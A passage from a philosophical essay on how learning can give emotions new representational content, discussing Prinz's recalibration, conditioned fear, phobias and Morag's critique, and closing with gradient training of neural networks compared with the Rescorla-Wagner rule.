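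Without feedback of this kind, a learned state can have a function only if it came from a mechanism that evolved to produce states of that sort. The more general the mechanism, the less precise the inherited function will be, unless the state is connected to others that already have content. A state does not acquire a function merely because it results from experience or is useful now. For example, the musicians' deafness would not acquire a function if it happened to help them sleep through traffic noise. But if some of them kept playing without earplugs because they slept better, we might say that their habit had acquired one.

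## How learning can give an emotion a new content

Anger has a function before a person learns anything, so learning can give it a new content only by changing what an existing state represents. Romantic jealousy is a good test case. It often feels much like anger, which on Prinz's theory represents a demeaning offence, but it seems to be about something more specific, a lover's infidelity.

Prinz takes up this problem in *Basic Emotions and Natural Kinds*, a chapter of *Gut Reactions*. He calls an emotion basic if it does not derive from any other emotion, and he thinks all other emotions derive from the basic ones. Griffiths had objected that the basic emotions lack the content needed to produce the others. Jealousy may involve ideas of infidelity, sex and entitlement, and no mixture of fear, anger and sadness contains any of these. The obvious remedy is to add the missing idea, so that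 jealousy is anger plus the thought that one's lover has been unfaithful. The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird defend a view of this kind.

Prinz rejects the remedy because no single thought occurs in every episode of jealousy. A woman may become jealous because she judges that her husband is having an affair, because he is home late again, or because his shirt smells of an unfamiliar perfume. Prinz concludes that these thoughts and perceptions cause jealousy without being parts of it. He holds that jealousy, like any other emotion, is a perception of bodily changes, but one that has acquired a new content through a process he calls recalibration.

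This account requires jealousy and guilt to involve the body, and many critics deny that they do. Prinz replies that we often use these words for long-lasting dispositions. A man can be jealous for years and feel a pang only when his wife comes home late. Prinz also cites a questionnaire study by Scherer and Wallbott (1994) with about 3,000 respondents in 37 countries. Of these, 28.1 per cent associated guilt with a lump in the throat, and 34.2 per cent associated shame with a faster heartbeat. Both figures were higher than any the study reported for disgust, a standard example of a bodily emotion. But the answers may reflect people's beliefs about guilt and shame rather than what happens in their bodies.

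### The spy's cough

Prinz takes the idea of recalibration from Dretske, who argued that a representation that evolved to respond to one thing can come to represent another. Prinz's example is a cough. Coughing evolved to clear the throat, but a spy can also cough to tell an accomplice that the microfilm has arrived, and the cough then represents the microfilm's arrival.

The spy's cough is still a cough, and it still has the function of clearing the throat. Similarly, Prinz thinks that when a judgement about infidelity sets off the bodily pattern of anger, the resulting state is both anger and jealousy. It represents both a demeaning offence and a lover's infidelity.

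A single state can therefore be both accurate and mistaken. Suppose a man who has never been unfaithful flirts with a colleague to humiliate his wife. Her reaction is accurate as anger but mistaken as jealousy. Similarly, a spy with a cold might successfully clear his throat and, by doing so, mislead his accomplice.

But the spy's cough gets its second meaning from an agreement, and anger involves no such agreement. So the example shows that one state can have two functions, but not that learning can add the second without anyone intending it. Prinz's explanation of how learning does this relies on the calibration file.

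### How a calibration file forms

A calibration file is a set of representations in long-term memory, each of which can trigger the same, or nearly the same, bodily response. Natural selection has disposed people to form such files for the basic emotions. Learning can add a new file that triggers an existing response. The emotion then represents the property that the items in the file collectively track, not what any one item represents. For example, a file might contain representations of a strange perfume, a late evening and a glance at a passer-by, which have little in common except that they may be signs of infidelity.

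Prinz describes how such a file forms using Schadenfreude, which is joy at another person's suffering. We can put his account in order as follows:

1. A man is already capable of joy, which on Prinz's theory represents that something satisfies one's goals.
2. A rival suffers a misfortune, and the man thinks that this satisfies his goals. The thought describes exactly what joy represents, so it triggers joy, just as the thought "I am in danger" can trigger fear.
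3. His memory comes to link other people's misfortunes with the bodily response of joy. Everyone remembers other people's misfortunes, but compassionate people lack this link.
4. The thought about his goals becomes unnecessary. Now the mere sound of someone screaming can delight him.

The second step requires the man to have a suitable concept already. Prinz says that to form a new file we generally have to recognise that the items in it relate to the theme of an existing emotion. He thinks children form the concept of danger from early experiences of fear, set off by snakes, darkness and the like. Pineda doubts this, pointing out that snakes and darkness are physically very different and that many ways of grouping them would leave out guns and exams. A lucky child might also rarely meet the things that set off early fear.

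This is a fair objection to Prinz's account of the concept, but it matters little for recalibration, which only requires that people have the concept. They may have learned it partly from adults' warnings. But recalibration starts from a thought that already has content.

### Losing a job

Suppose Jones becomes furious when she learns she has lost her job. If jealousy is an emotion in its own right, why isn't job-loss rage? Prinz answers that this is partly an accident of language, since many recalibrated emotions may have no name. But he also thinks Jones's fury differs from jealousy, because a judgement recalibrates an emotion only if it reliably causes the emotion, and this requires a lasting link in memory. A single judgement doesn't create such a link, so Jones has ordinary anger, with the loss of her job as its particular object. If she lost one job after another, until even an envelope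 from the personnel office enraged her, she might form such a link.

Prinz accepts that a recalibrated emotion may feel just like the original. Someone angry at a computer that keeps crashing may be in the same bodily state as when another person insults their honour. But they won't feel dishonoured by the computer, because their anger at it does not come from the file that tracks insults to honour. On this view, what an episode of anger represents depends partly on which file set it off.

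### Blending

Prinz thinks that emotions can also acquire new contents by blending, which combines two bodily patterns into a new one, whereas recalibration gives an existing pattern new triggers. His main example is contempt, which he suggests is a blend of anger and disgust. Someone who sees a morally offensive act may feel both at once. After several such encounters, the combination is stored in memory as a unit, and the person can then feel contempt without mixing the two again.

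Prinz thinks that a blend of emotions represents whatever it has the function of detecting, which depends on what caused it to form. If moral offences caused contempt to form, it represents moral offences. An insulting waiter who serves rotten fish is both offensive and disgusting, but he does not count unless he has also done something morally wrong. Prinz's reason is that a blend doesn't have the structure of a phrase like "yellow and blue", which refers to things that are both yellow and blue. Other blends may simply combine the contents of their parts. For example, Prinz suggests that romantic love is a blend of lust and attachment and represents their combination.

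Jealousy may involve both processes. A person who discovers an affair may have thoughts of loss, offence and contamination, which cause sadness, anger and disgust. These emotions blend, and a new file links the blend to signs of infidelity. In support, Prinz describes an informal pilot study in which people read about an unfaithful lover and rated how well photographs of faces fitted the story. Faces showing anger, sadness and disgust all got high ratings. But this is weak evidence for a blend, because people would give the same ratings if a betrayed lover had these emotions separately or one after another.

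Blending has an advantage over recalibration because a stored blend is a new state, so we can say what caused it to form. But its early causes have too much influence on its content, as with the child whose first "dog" was a tame fox. If someone first felt the mixture towards a few hypocrites, their contempt for a bully might then be a mistake.

### A reliable link is not yet a function

Prinz argues that if a certain kind of judgement reliably causes an emotion, the condition the judgement is about will come to cause it reliably too. He concludes that jealousy comes to represent infidelity once the right calibration file is in place. But on his own theory, an emotion can register a reliable cause without representing it, as fear registers a racing heart. A calibration file could likewise make anger register infidelity without changing what anger represents. For the files of basic emotions,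 natural selection supplies the function that representation requires, but for jealousy that function has to come from something within a person's life.

Appealing to what caused a state to form does not help explain how jealousy comes to refer to infidelity. In his contribution to *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003), edited by Anthony Hatzimoysis, Prinz says that a mental state refers only to those reliable causes for which it was "initially generated". Evolution generated anger to detect offences, so anger would not refer to infidelity as such. Prinz could say that anger under the control of the jealousy file counts as a new state, which formed in response to infidelity. But then fear under the control of a file of exams would also be a new state. As Pineda notes, Prinz treats fear of exams as ordinary fear with a learned trigger, so he needs some other way to distinguish it from jealousy.

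Dretske's idea of recruitment sets a stricter condition. A state acquires the function of indicating something only if it gains control of a movement because it indicates that thing. In jealousy, the perception of the perfume gains control of a bodily response. So the perception might acquire the function of indicating infidelity, but the anger would do so only if it also gained control of some behaviour.

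Prinz suggests that emotions may have "behaviour files" containing cultural scripts for what to do when one has the emotion. He mentions research by Nisbett and Cohen (1995) on white men in the American South, who seem to feel dishonoured especially intensely, and suggests that anger at dishonour may be more likely to lead to revenge. If that anger came to control revenge because it indicated a breach of the honour code, it would meet Dretske's condition. Prinz's suggestion doesn't establish that the anger came to control revenge for this reason.

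Recruitment also requires the items in the file to indicate the new condition, and they may not. For example, a man might be convinced that his wife has affairs, though she has always been faithful. His suspicions link her late evenings and her new perfume to a jealous reaction. Nothing in his file indicates infidelity, since he would be jealous whatever she did. Yet his jealousy surely represents infidelity, which is why it is always mistaken. Its content seems to come from the thoughts about infidelity that built the file. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the emotion's new content depend on the content of a concept rather than on what the emotion detects.

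The last condition is that the person kept or strengthened the link because of its effects. Prinz's account of Schadenfreude does not include any such effects. The link might form by mere pairing, without the man benefiting from his response to suffering.

Prinz mentions a better example in passing. He suggests that some soldiers develop a blend of anger and joy to cope with the trauma of war, because a soldier who enjoys his anger may find it easier to kill. If the blend persists because of this effect, it has a function, but that function may be to sustain fighting rather than to detect anything. Prinz offers this as a possibility and cites no study of soldiers.

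We could add the missing condition to Prinz's account. Suppose a woman's jealousy leads her to ask questions, and she sometimes discovers an affair. Signs that preceded a discovery continue to make her jealous, while signs that didn't lead to one stop doing so. Her file of signs would then acquire the function of detecting infidelity, because the signs remain in it as a result of having helped her detect affairs. Jealous people may rarely get such clear feedback in real life, since finding nothing in a partner's pockets doesn't prove that the partner is faithful.

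Millikan's derived functions don't easily explain how learning could give an emotion a new content. If the mechanism that adds triggers to fear evolved to match fear to the dangers in an animal's surroundings, a learned link between exams and fear would inherit the function of producing fear when an exam is a danger. Fear would still represent danger, and learning would only have given it a new trigger.

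### New triggers for an unchanged theme

On a rival reading, most supposed cases of recalibration are like this. People learn which things are dangers or offences, but fear and anger still represent danger and offence. This reading can be built from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's chapter in Hatzimoysis's volume, although they are arguing against the view that an emotion contains a thought that defines it.

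D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish natural emotion kinds from what they call cognitive sharpenings. They count fear, anger and jealousy among the natural emotion kinds, which are products of evolved mechanisms that evaluate situations without using language. A cognitive sharpening is a type that we construct by grouping episodes of an emotion that share a thought. For example, we could group every case of anger at a university's refusal to grant tenure and call it "tenure rage". D'Arms and Jacobson don't object to this, but they don't think that it identifies another mechanism.

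Their evidence is that people often feel a natural emotion that conflicts with their own judgement. People who are afraid of flying usually know it is safer than driving to the airport, yet the fear returns on every flight. But nobody keeps having tenure rage after learning that they got tenure. In another example, someone who failed to get tenure resents the decision as a wrong, but years later decides it was just. They think he may still be disposed to anger at the senior members of his department, but will no longer resent them.

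Prinz describes a case that fits this pattern. When a jealous person realises that their suspicions were mistaken, he says, the anger in their jealousy may remain. If only anger remains, the judgement about infidelity seems to be what made the state jealousy.

But an emotion's persistence against one's judgement doesn't show that learning can't give it a new content. D'Arms and Jacobson explain persistence by a mechanism that evaluates things independently of judgement, and a well-established calibration file could be such a mechanism. The perfume might give a woman a pang of jealousy even though she knows that her husband was buying it for her. Persistence therefore shows that an emotion doesn't depend on a current judgement, whether evolution or learning is responsible, but it doesn't show what the emotion represents.

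Barlassina and Newen (2014), in *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion*, offer a different way to account for jealousy. They hold that an emotion consists of bodily perceptions integrated with representations of external objects or events. The part of jealousy that concerns infidelity could then be a representation of the affair, and the bodily part would not need a new content. They could accept Prinz's point that the triggers vary, as long as each trigger led the jealous person to represent something about the lover. A feeling that outlasts the suspicion is harder for them to explain. They would have to say that it is now directed at something else or is no longer jealousy.

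### Telling a new trigger from a new content

The way learned states get their functions gives us a test for whether an emotion has acquired a new content. When a new condition comes to set off an emotion, we should look for cases where that condition holds but the emotion's old theme does not. If the link between the condition and the emotion persists because of what the emotion achieves in those cases, the emotion has acquired a new content. If the link depends on the old theme, so that feedback in those cases would tend to weaken it, learning has only added a trigger.

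The spy's cough passes this test. It informs the accomplice whether or not there is anything in the spy's throat, and the spies keep the code because it does so. Fear of exams does not pass it. Exams frighten students because failing them has consequences, and a student who finds out that an exam doesn't count will usually stop being afraid. Even if the fear persists, it doesn't gain a new content, because its persistence achieves nothing.

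P'a-leng, a disorder found in China in which a mild breeze can cause terror, is a harder case. Prinz at first treats the terror as ordinary fear, which represents danger. Later in *Gut Reactions* he decides that this was too hasty. Because the sufferer has a file that links fear with coldness, Prinz now thinks the emotion is "fear-of-the-cold" and represents a particular kind of danger.

If the emotion represented cold itself, a sufferer's terror at a mild breeze would be accurate, which can't be right. Prinz avoids this by taking the emotion to represent danger from cold. But danger from cold is always danger, so the supposed new condition never holds without the old theme. Nothing could then show that the link persists for the sake of the new condition alone.

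The narrower content would make a difference if, say, a sufferer panicked at a draught from a window that a burglar had just forced open. The terror would be accurate as fear but mistaken as fear of the cold. But we can describe the mistake without a new content, because the particular object of the fear is the draught, which is harmless. Prinz's first verdict, that p'a-leng is fear with an unusual trigger, therefore seems better.

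Schadenfreude also looks like a new trigger rather than a new content, but for a different reason. Joy represents that something satisfies one's goals, so whether it is accurate depends on what one wants. The man who delights in a stranger's scream may have come to want other people to suffer, in which case the scream satisfies his goals and his joy is accurate under its old content. If he has no such wish, his joy may be inaccurate, a response left over from when the people suffering were his rivals. Neither explanation requires joy to represent suffering.

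The same reasoning applies to feeling dishonoured. Someone who accepts an honour code will count more things as demeaning offences, but their anger can still represent demeaning offences. So changes in what people value explain many cases that look like changes in content.

Jealousy is the most promising candidate for an emotion with a new content. The items in a jealous person's file seem to belong there because they are signs of infidelity, not because they are insulting. The smell of perfume is not an insult, and a wife who learns that her husband's late evenings were all spent at work may stop minding them but still react to the perfume. This is not decisive, because she might care about infidelity only as an offence.

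The criterion can be applied to a couple who have agreed that each may have affairs, and who sincerely don't regard them as offences. If neither is ever jealous, that would suggest their earlier jealousy was anger with a special set of triggers. But if one of them is still jealous, and this prompts the couple to spend more time together when an affair threatens to end the relationship, the jealousy would be doing something useful where there was no offence, which anger's theme can't explain.

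Even so, learning may not have supplied the new theme. D'Arms and Jacobson think that jealousy evolved to monitor possible losses of affection or allegiance, especially but not only from mates. On their view, the couple's jealousy has the content it always had, and learning has only taught them what an approaching loss looks like. Their view also explains why a child can be jealous of a new baby, which is hard to understand if jealousy represents a lover's infidelity.

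Comparing cultures may not settle whether jealousy is learned. Margaret Mead reported in 1928 that Samoans lived without sexual jealousy, which would suggest that it is learned, but Prinz notes that most emotion researchers now think some emotions are universal. Finding jealousy everywhere would not show that it is innate either, since Prinz points out that some blends may be so easy to acquire that they appear all over the world. Studies of how individuals' jealousy changes would be more useful. If a person's jealousy came to follow whichever signs had led to discoveries, that would be evidence that learning had given it a function of its own.

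## Conditioned fears, phobias and the question of error

Fear is easier to study than jealousy, because experimenters can choose which signs come before a harm and when that pairing ends. The 2023 review *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes the usual procedure. An experimenter plays a tone to a rat and then gives it an electric shock. After a few repetitions, the tone alone makes the rat freeze, or stop all movement except breathing. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without the shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction.

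During extinction the tone still sounds but no shock follows, so we can ask whether the rat's fear has become mistaken. The answer depends on whether the fear originally represented the tone, a coming shock, or danger in general.

### Tone, shock or danger

If a rat's conditioned fear represents the tone, it is accurate whenever the tone plays, even after the shocks stop. But then it is hard to see why the fear fades. On Buckner's theory, a state represents whatever an animal's corrections tend to make it track, and the rat is corrected when the tone plays and no shock follows. A producer-side theorist like Neander can still say that some state in the rat's brain represents the tone, since the rat has to hear the tone to fear it. But that state is not the fear, and it is as accurate during extinction as it was before.

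A coming shock is a better candidate, but it fails the test we applied to jealousy, because there is never a coming shock without a danger. So the fear still represents danger, and the tone has become one more thing that triggers it. (Prinz would say that it has entered the calibration file for fear.)

The link between the tone and the fear may have a narrower content of its own. The shock arrives whether or not the rat freezes, so the effects of freezing in the experiment can't explain why the link exists. Any function the link has must come from the evolved capacity for conditioning, as Garson and Papineau hold for a dog that connects a bell with food. The link is then supposed to match the regularity that shocks follow the tone.

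A danger is a real chance of harm. If fear were accurate only when harm followed, someone who feared a cobra and got away unhurt would have been mistaken. So the rat's fear is accurate while the experimenter is giving shocks and inaccurate once the experimenter has switched them off. At the first tone without a shock, the fear is as reasonable as the swimmer's fear of the replica shark. Like that fear, it is inaccurate because there is no real chance of harm.

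### When extinguished fear returns

Such mistakes would soon end if extinction simply undid the conditioning. Classical models of conditioning imply this, but according to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), researchers now widely reject it. One reason is that the fear comes back. In *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting* (2002), Quirk gave rats seven pairings of a tone with a shock and, an hour later, twenty tones without shocks, then tested different groups after delays of up to 14 days. The longer the delay, the more the rats froze, and by the tenth day their freezing had returned to its original level. Yet when they went through extinction again, their fear faded faster than the first time. The rats had evidently kept something from both the conditioning and the extinction.

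Lebron et al. (2004) conclude that extinction creates a second long-term memory, which competes with the first for control of behaviour. Their laboratory had earlier found that rats with damage to a lower middle part of the frontal lobes lost their fear normally during extinction but could not recall the extinction the next day, although not all findings about this region are consistent. Fear also tends to return if a rat hears the tone in a different place from where extinction happened, or after a reminder such as a mild shock.

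Extinguished fear also returns in people. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, cover 242 studies, most of which tested for the return of fear about a day after extinction. The studies differed too much to pool, so the review gives no overall measure of how strongly fear returns. In a 2025 experiment, *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery*, people's expectation of a shock, ratings of fear and startle responses returned, but their skin sweating did not. The effect on expectation was several times larger than the effect on felt fear or startle. This fits the idea that the cue revives a prediction of the shock in particular, though people may find it easier to report what they expect than how afraid they are.

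Theories of content differ on whether the rat that freezes on the tenth day is mistaken. On a formation account, the link represents a coming shock because pairings of tone and shock formed it. Later events don't change this, so the rat is now mistaken. On Dretske's early version of the account, the answer depends on when the learning ended, and Fodor objected that nothing marks this. If the learning ended with the seventh shock, the link represents a coming shock and has been wrong ever since. If it included the twenty tones of extinction, then only 7 of the 27 tones (about 26 per cent) came before a shock, far from the certainty that Dretske required. In that case the link never represented a coming shock, so it cannot be wrong about one.

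Accounts that emphasise feedback might imply that the link's content has lapsed. Functions can lapse. Ostrich wings, for example, are no longer for flying. If only recent feedback counts, the link lost its function at some point during extinction, and the freezing on the tenth day is neither accurate nor inaccurate. This is hard to accept, because the rat seems to be making a mistake when it freezes that day.

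There are two ways to avoid this result. First, the rat's fear gets its content from evolution, so it can be wrong about danger whatever happens to the learned link. Second, if extinction adds a new memory and leaves the old one in place, then the learned link still exists because of the seven shocks, which is what a backward-looking theory requires for the link to keep its function.

The second answer depends on what extinction does to the brain, which may vary. *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, by Myers, Ressler and Davis, reports that fear barely returned in rats that went through extinction between ten minutes and an hour after conditioning, but returned moderately or strongly in rats that waited one to three days. Early extinction might therefore erase the link. But Quirk's rats waited only an hour and their fear returned completely, and fear also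 returned in several other experiments with same-day extinction. Stronger evidence for erasure comes from a 2020 study of mice, *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*. Mice that explored a new arena two hours before a special form of extinction showed no return of fear a month later, in a new place or after a reminder. The paper interprets this as evidence that the extinction memory lasted, which is compatible with the old link surviving too.

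Feedback could alter the function if it gave the old response a new use. Suppose the experimenter stops the shocks and instead drops food whenever the rat freezes at the tone. Freezing would persist because of the food, so on any account that bases functions on effects, getting food would become its function. A rat that froze at the tone on the tenth day would not be making a mistake, though we would have little reason to keep calling its state fear.

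According to the 2019 review *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, the second memory gives the cue a further meaning, such as safety, and the context helps to settle which meaning applies. If the rat has learned that the tone is safe in this box, its memory is correct and implies nothing about any other box. Anderson and colleagues mention a proposal by the psychologist Mark Bouton that the passing of time also acts as a change of context. So the rat that freezes on the tenth day may have two correct memories, one of shocks and one of a safe period, and be wrong only about which applies now.

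### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Quirk's rats felt the shocks themselves, but animals can also acquire a fear by watching others. In the experiment by Mineka and colleagues that Prinz cites, monkeys watched their parents react to snakes. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that five of the six observers became afraid, and that their fear spread to snake-like things and new places. To find out whether monkeys would learn to fear just any object this way, the experimenters had to show them exactly the same fear directed at different objects.

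Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, filmed monkeys that were terrified of a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the tapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. They divided 22 laboratory-reared monkeys into two groups, and each group watched one version in twelve sessions over three to four weeks. Afterwards each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or artificial flowers to get food. The monkeys that had watched the snake version now hesitated much longer than before and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. The monkeys that had watched the flower version reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

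A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, gave the same result with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In a related experiment, monkeys learned to use the same videotaped flowers as signs of a reward about as fast as they did with snakes, so the flowers were not simply hard to learn about.

This is a problem for an account on which a state's content is determined by what formed it. The observers had never met a snake. They learned their fear from a picture of a toy snake next to a frightened monkey, so on that account it would represent toy snakes or pictures of them, and they would be mistaken if a cobra frightened them. It is much more natural to say that they were mistaken about the toy, and derived functions give this result. If monkeys evolved a capacity to learn about dangers from the reactions of others, the fear they acquire through it is supposed to occur when there is a danger. The toy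 was harmless, so the fear was false, but only because the experimenters had given the monkeys misleading evidence.

The difference between snakes and flowers also makes the inherited function more precise. A capacity that links fear to anything at all would leave open what the new fear is supposed to respond to, as Shea argued about conditioning in general. The monkeys' capacity is more selective, so it was more plausibly selected for responding to certain dangers. The monkeys' fear of crocodiles counts against the narrower view that the capacity was selected for snakes and that the fear represents snakes, not danger. Cook and Mineka admit that they have little evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, and that the fear may have spread from snakes to things that look like them. But if the fear represented snakes, a monkey that fled from an attacking crocodile would be making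 a mistake.

However, the result with flowers weakens Dretske's 1986 proposal about animals that can learn any number of new signs for the same thing, since these monkeys could learn only some signs of danger by watching others. Learning from pain seems less selective, since Cook and Mineka note that people's skin responds very quickly to pictures of flowers as well as snakes when they are paired with a shock.

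*Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex* points out that some monkeys bred in captivity fear snakes without ever having met one, so the tapes may have partly brought out a fear the monkeys already had. The evolutionary explanation is also unsettled. *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes* (2019) warns against relying too heavily on simple laboratory pictures to support it.

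### What goes wrong in a phobia

A phobia is an intense fear that persists even though the person often knows there is little to be afraid of. Cook and Mineka note that fears of snakes, spiders and heights are fairly common, while fears of guns, knives and electrical outlets are not, although the latter objects are at least as likely to be involved in a painful experience.

*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka 2001) explains this by an evolved fear module, a specialised brain system that responds automatically to the kinds of threat our ancestors faced and that conscious thought can hardly influence. In an experiment that Griffiths describes, people saw pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms too briefly to identify them. Snake phobics still sweated more at the snakes, and spider phobics at the spiders. On this view, a phobic fear is a misfire, in which a crude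 cue sets off the system when there is no danger.

But a fear can be false without any malfunction. Griffiths says that the principles behind such fast reactions are "heuristically survival-enhancing" and don't preserve truth. A system that was selected to react to anything snake-shaped is working as it should when it reacts to a grass snake. The fear is still false, because no danger is present. A teleosemanticist should therefore separate the question of whether a fear is false from the question of whether something in the brain has broken down.

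Other phobias may come from over-general learning. After a dog bites him, a boy may become afraid of all dogs. If his fear represented the kind of thing that formed it, we would have to decide whether that was this dog, this breed or dogs in general, and his fear of a neighbour's spaniel would be mistaken on some choices but not on others. If his fear represents danger, we do not have to choose, because his fear of the spaniel is false if the spaniel is harmless, however widely he has generalised.

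The learning system can also work perfectly on a bad sample. Suppose that every dog the boy has met was a badly trained guard dog. His expectation about dogs matches all his experience, so it would be odd to say he over-generalised, but his fear of the spaniel is still false. A bad sample can also leave a creature without a fear it needs. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026) describes monkeys that first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes and later acquired less fear, or none, when they saw a frightened monkey. If one with no fear of snakes met a cobra, its fear system would fail to do its job without misrepresenting anything, because no fear would occur.

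If a phobia results only from a bad sample, then better experience should correct it. Exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear, relies on this, and Anderson and colleagues treat the return of extinguished fear as a laboratory model of relapse after exposure therapy. The rat results suggest that better experience might not be enough, because it may add a memory of harmless dogs without removing the memory of the bite.

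People with phobias also tend to avoid what they fear, which deprives them of the better sample. Leaving the room brings relief, and relief strengthens the habit of leaving, so that habit acquires the function of ending the fear. The fear itself does not gain a new function, because bringing about its own end is not why it persists. If the fear of spiders persisted because of what it achieves when there is no danger, it would acquire a new content by the test we applied to jealousy. The fear therefore still represents danger, and in the presence of a house spider it is still false.

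### Morag's argument that emotions do not track danger

So far we have assumed that fears are normally about dangers and that phobias are exceptions. Morag (2017), in *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, denies this. Her target is the view that emotions aim at tracking core relational themes. She distinguishes two ways in which an emotion might track its theme:

- Accuracy: if the theme were absent, the person would not have the emotion.
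- Sensitivity: if the theme is present, the person has the emotion under normal conditions.

Some philosophers claim that emotions are both accurate and sensitive. Morag counts Prinz among them, because he says that emotions are "reliably caused by relational properties that pertain to well-being". Others claim only that emotions are accurate. On the weakest version, which Morag calls normative, emotions aim at tracking but may be neither accurate nor sensitive.

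Morag thinks the experiments philosophers cite can't establish accuracy or sensitivity, because they deal with extreme or stereotyped situations such as gory films, electric shocks and smiling faces. Most emotions occur at home or at work and concern people we know well. She relies on common knowledge for these, and defends it as a respectable source of evidence. We tell each other not to take things personally and to count to ten before getting angry. People "transfer" emotions, as when a man resents his boss because she reminds him of his domineering mother, whether or not the boss is domineering. People with unfaithful thoughts become jealous of faithful partners. She argues against sensitivity by pointing out that the same rude driving annoys us on one day and leaves us indifferent on another.

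Morag also argues that evolution could not have made danger the target. Bears share a typical look, so a biological system could plausibly respond to them as a kind. But dangers have very little in common that a brain could detect, and Morag thinks only creatures with concepts can group them together. If we narrow danger to threats to life and limb, she says, we leave out most of what people fear, such as exams and public speaking.

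The common knowledge is weaker evidence than it looks. People have sayings about misplaced anger because it is more noticeable than anger at a real insult. Psychotherapy patients, whom she also mentions, are people whose emotions have caused them trouble, so they are no more typical than people in a laboratory. But she is right that nobody has counted how often everyday emotions fit, so it would be rash to conclude that they usually do.

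The argument about bears leaves out the effect of conditioning. A tone and a snake don't resemble each other, yet either can frighten an animal, and the tone does so because it was paired with pain. An animal that learns in this way doesn't need a concept of danger to group tones and snakes together, because pain groups them. This works only for harms that the animal can feel or see others react to. Fear of exams does require a concept of danger, as we saw, but adults have that concept.

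Morag herself proposes that emotions represent nothing. Something becomes emotionally important to us when we connect it in imagination with things that mattered to us in the past, so all emotions are more or less like the man's resentment of his boss. The return of fear fits this proposal quite well, since the tone revives an old experience. Extinction fits it less well, because the rat's fear has faded by the twentieth tone without a shock, even though that tone resembles past tones as closely as the first one did. Morag could say that the tone now also recalls calm occasions, but then the response depends on whether harm followed, which is the kind of dependence she denies.

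### Functions that are rarely performed

Morag does not refute the normative version, which is the one teleosemantics needs. Fear can have a function that it rarely performs, as sperm do, and Price's theory explicitly allows most fears to be false alarms.

Natural selection might preserve a very inaccurate fear because, as with the vervet monkeys' eagle calls, a false alarm does much less harm than a miss. Suppose that an animal uses one unit of energy when it hides and loses a hundred when it meets a predator unprepared, and that hiding always works. If it hid at signs that were right one time in fifty, it would be wrong 98 per cent of the time but still better off than if it ignored them.

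This explains false alarms much better than it explains Morag's cases against sensitivity. If missing a danger is so harmful, misses should be rare. A defender can say that failing to be annoyed by a driver does no harm. That is probably true, but it does not explain why some people are too calm about a real threat. The monkeys that first saw a calm companion suggest a better answer. Learning can switch off a response as well as switch one on, and past experience that gave no cause for alarm may leave people indifferent when they should not be.

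Morag objects that the normative version makes adults implausibly irrational and cannot explain why emotions so often fail to fit. Fear learning partly answers both objections. A fear that outlasts the shocks, or that comes from a doctored videotape, is false without being irrational, and we can say where it came from. The man's resentment of his boss may be a similar case, in which years with his mother trained the response and the boss resembles her closely enough to trigger it.

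On this reading, his resentment represents an offence and is false if his boss has done nothing wrong. Whether Morag's reading is better depends partly on what happens next. If the boss is considerate for a year and his resentment fades, it was responding, however poorly, to how she treated him. If it stays just as strong however she behaves, and the same is true of most people's emotions towards those they know, the claim that such emotions have the function of detecting offences would need other support.

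## Whether gradient training gives functions to parts of a network

A boy who becomes afraid of dogs already has the capacity for fear, which got its function from evolution. An artificial neural network has no evolved emotions for learning to build on, so if a state inside it has a function that doesn't depend on anybody's intentions, that function must have come from training.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She asks to see how the network reached this score. She points to one neuron in the middle, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses her credit. On a teleosemantic theory, the bank's answer can be right only if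 training gives no function to that neuron.

### Training a single weight

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit's activity affects the next unit. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program gives the network an input, compares the output with a target, and calculates the loss, a measure of the mismatch. Gradient training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss.

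The smallest possible example has one weight, w. If the input is 1, the output is simply w. Suppose the target is also 1. A common choice for the loss is half the squared error:

loss = ½ × (1 − w)²

The slope of this loss is −(1 − w). As long as w is below 1 the slope is negative, which means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient training moves w against the slope, by a fraction of the slope's size that engineers call the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rule is:

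new w = w + 0.5 × (1 − w)

If w starts at 0, it moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each step halves the gap between the output and the target, so the steps get smaller.

Real networks have far more weights. Even SmartCredit, a small imaginary network, has about 150,000. Backpropagation calculates a separate slope for each weight by tracing the error back from the output through the layers. Each weight therefore gets its own correction, whereas natural selection acts on a heart only through the survival and reproduction of the whole animal.

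### The same rule in conditioning

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how a cue, such as a tone, comes to predict a shock. It concerns the strength of the association between them, V, and the greatest strength that the shock can support, λ. After each pairing:

change in V = rate × (λ − the total V of all the cues present)

The rate depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the kind of shock. If the tone is the only cue, λ is 1 and the rate is 0.5, then V goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. This is the update we have just seen, with the association in place of the weight and the shock in place of the target. (Engineers already had the rule. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described it in 1960 as a way of training simple networks.)

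Because the rule subtracts the total for all the cues, what an animal learns about one cue depends on what it has learned about the others. Suppose that after three pairings the experimenter adds a new light to the tone. The tone already predicts most of the shock, so the remaining error is small and the animal learns little about the light.

| Trial | Cues | Prediction before the shock | Error | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards |
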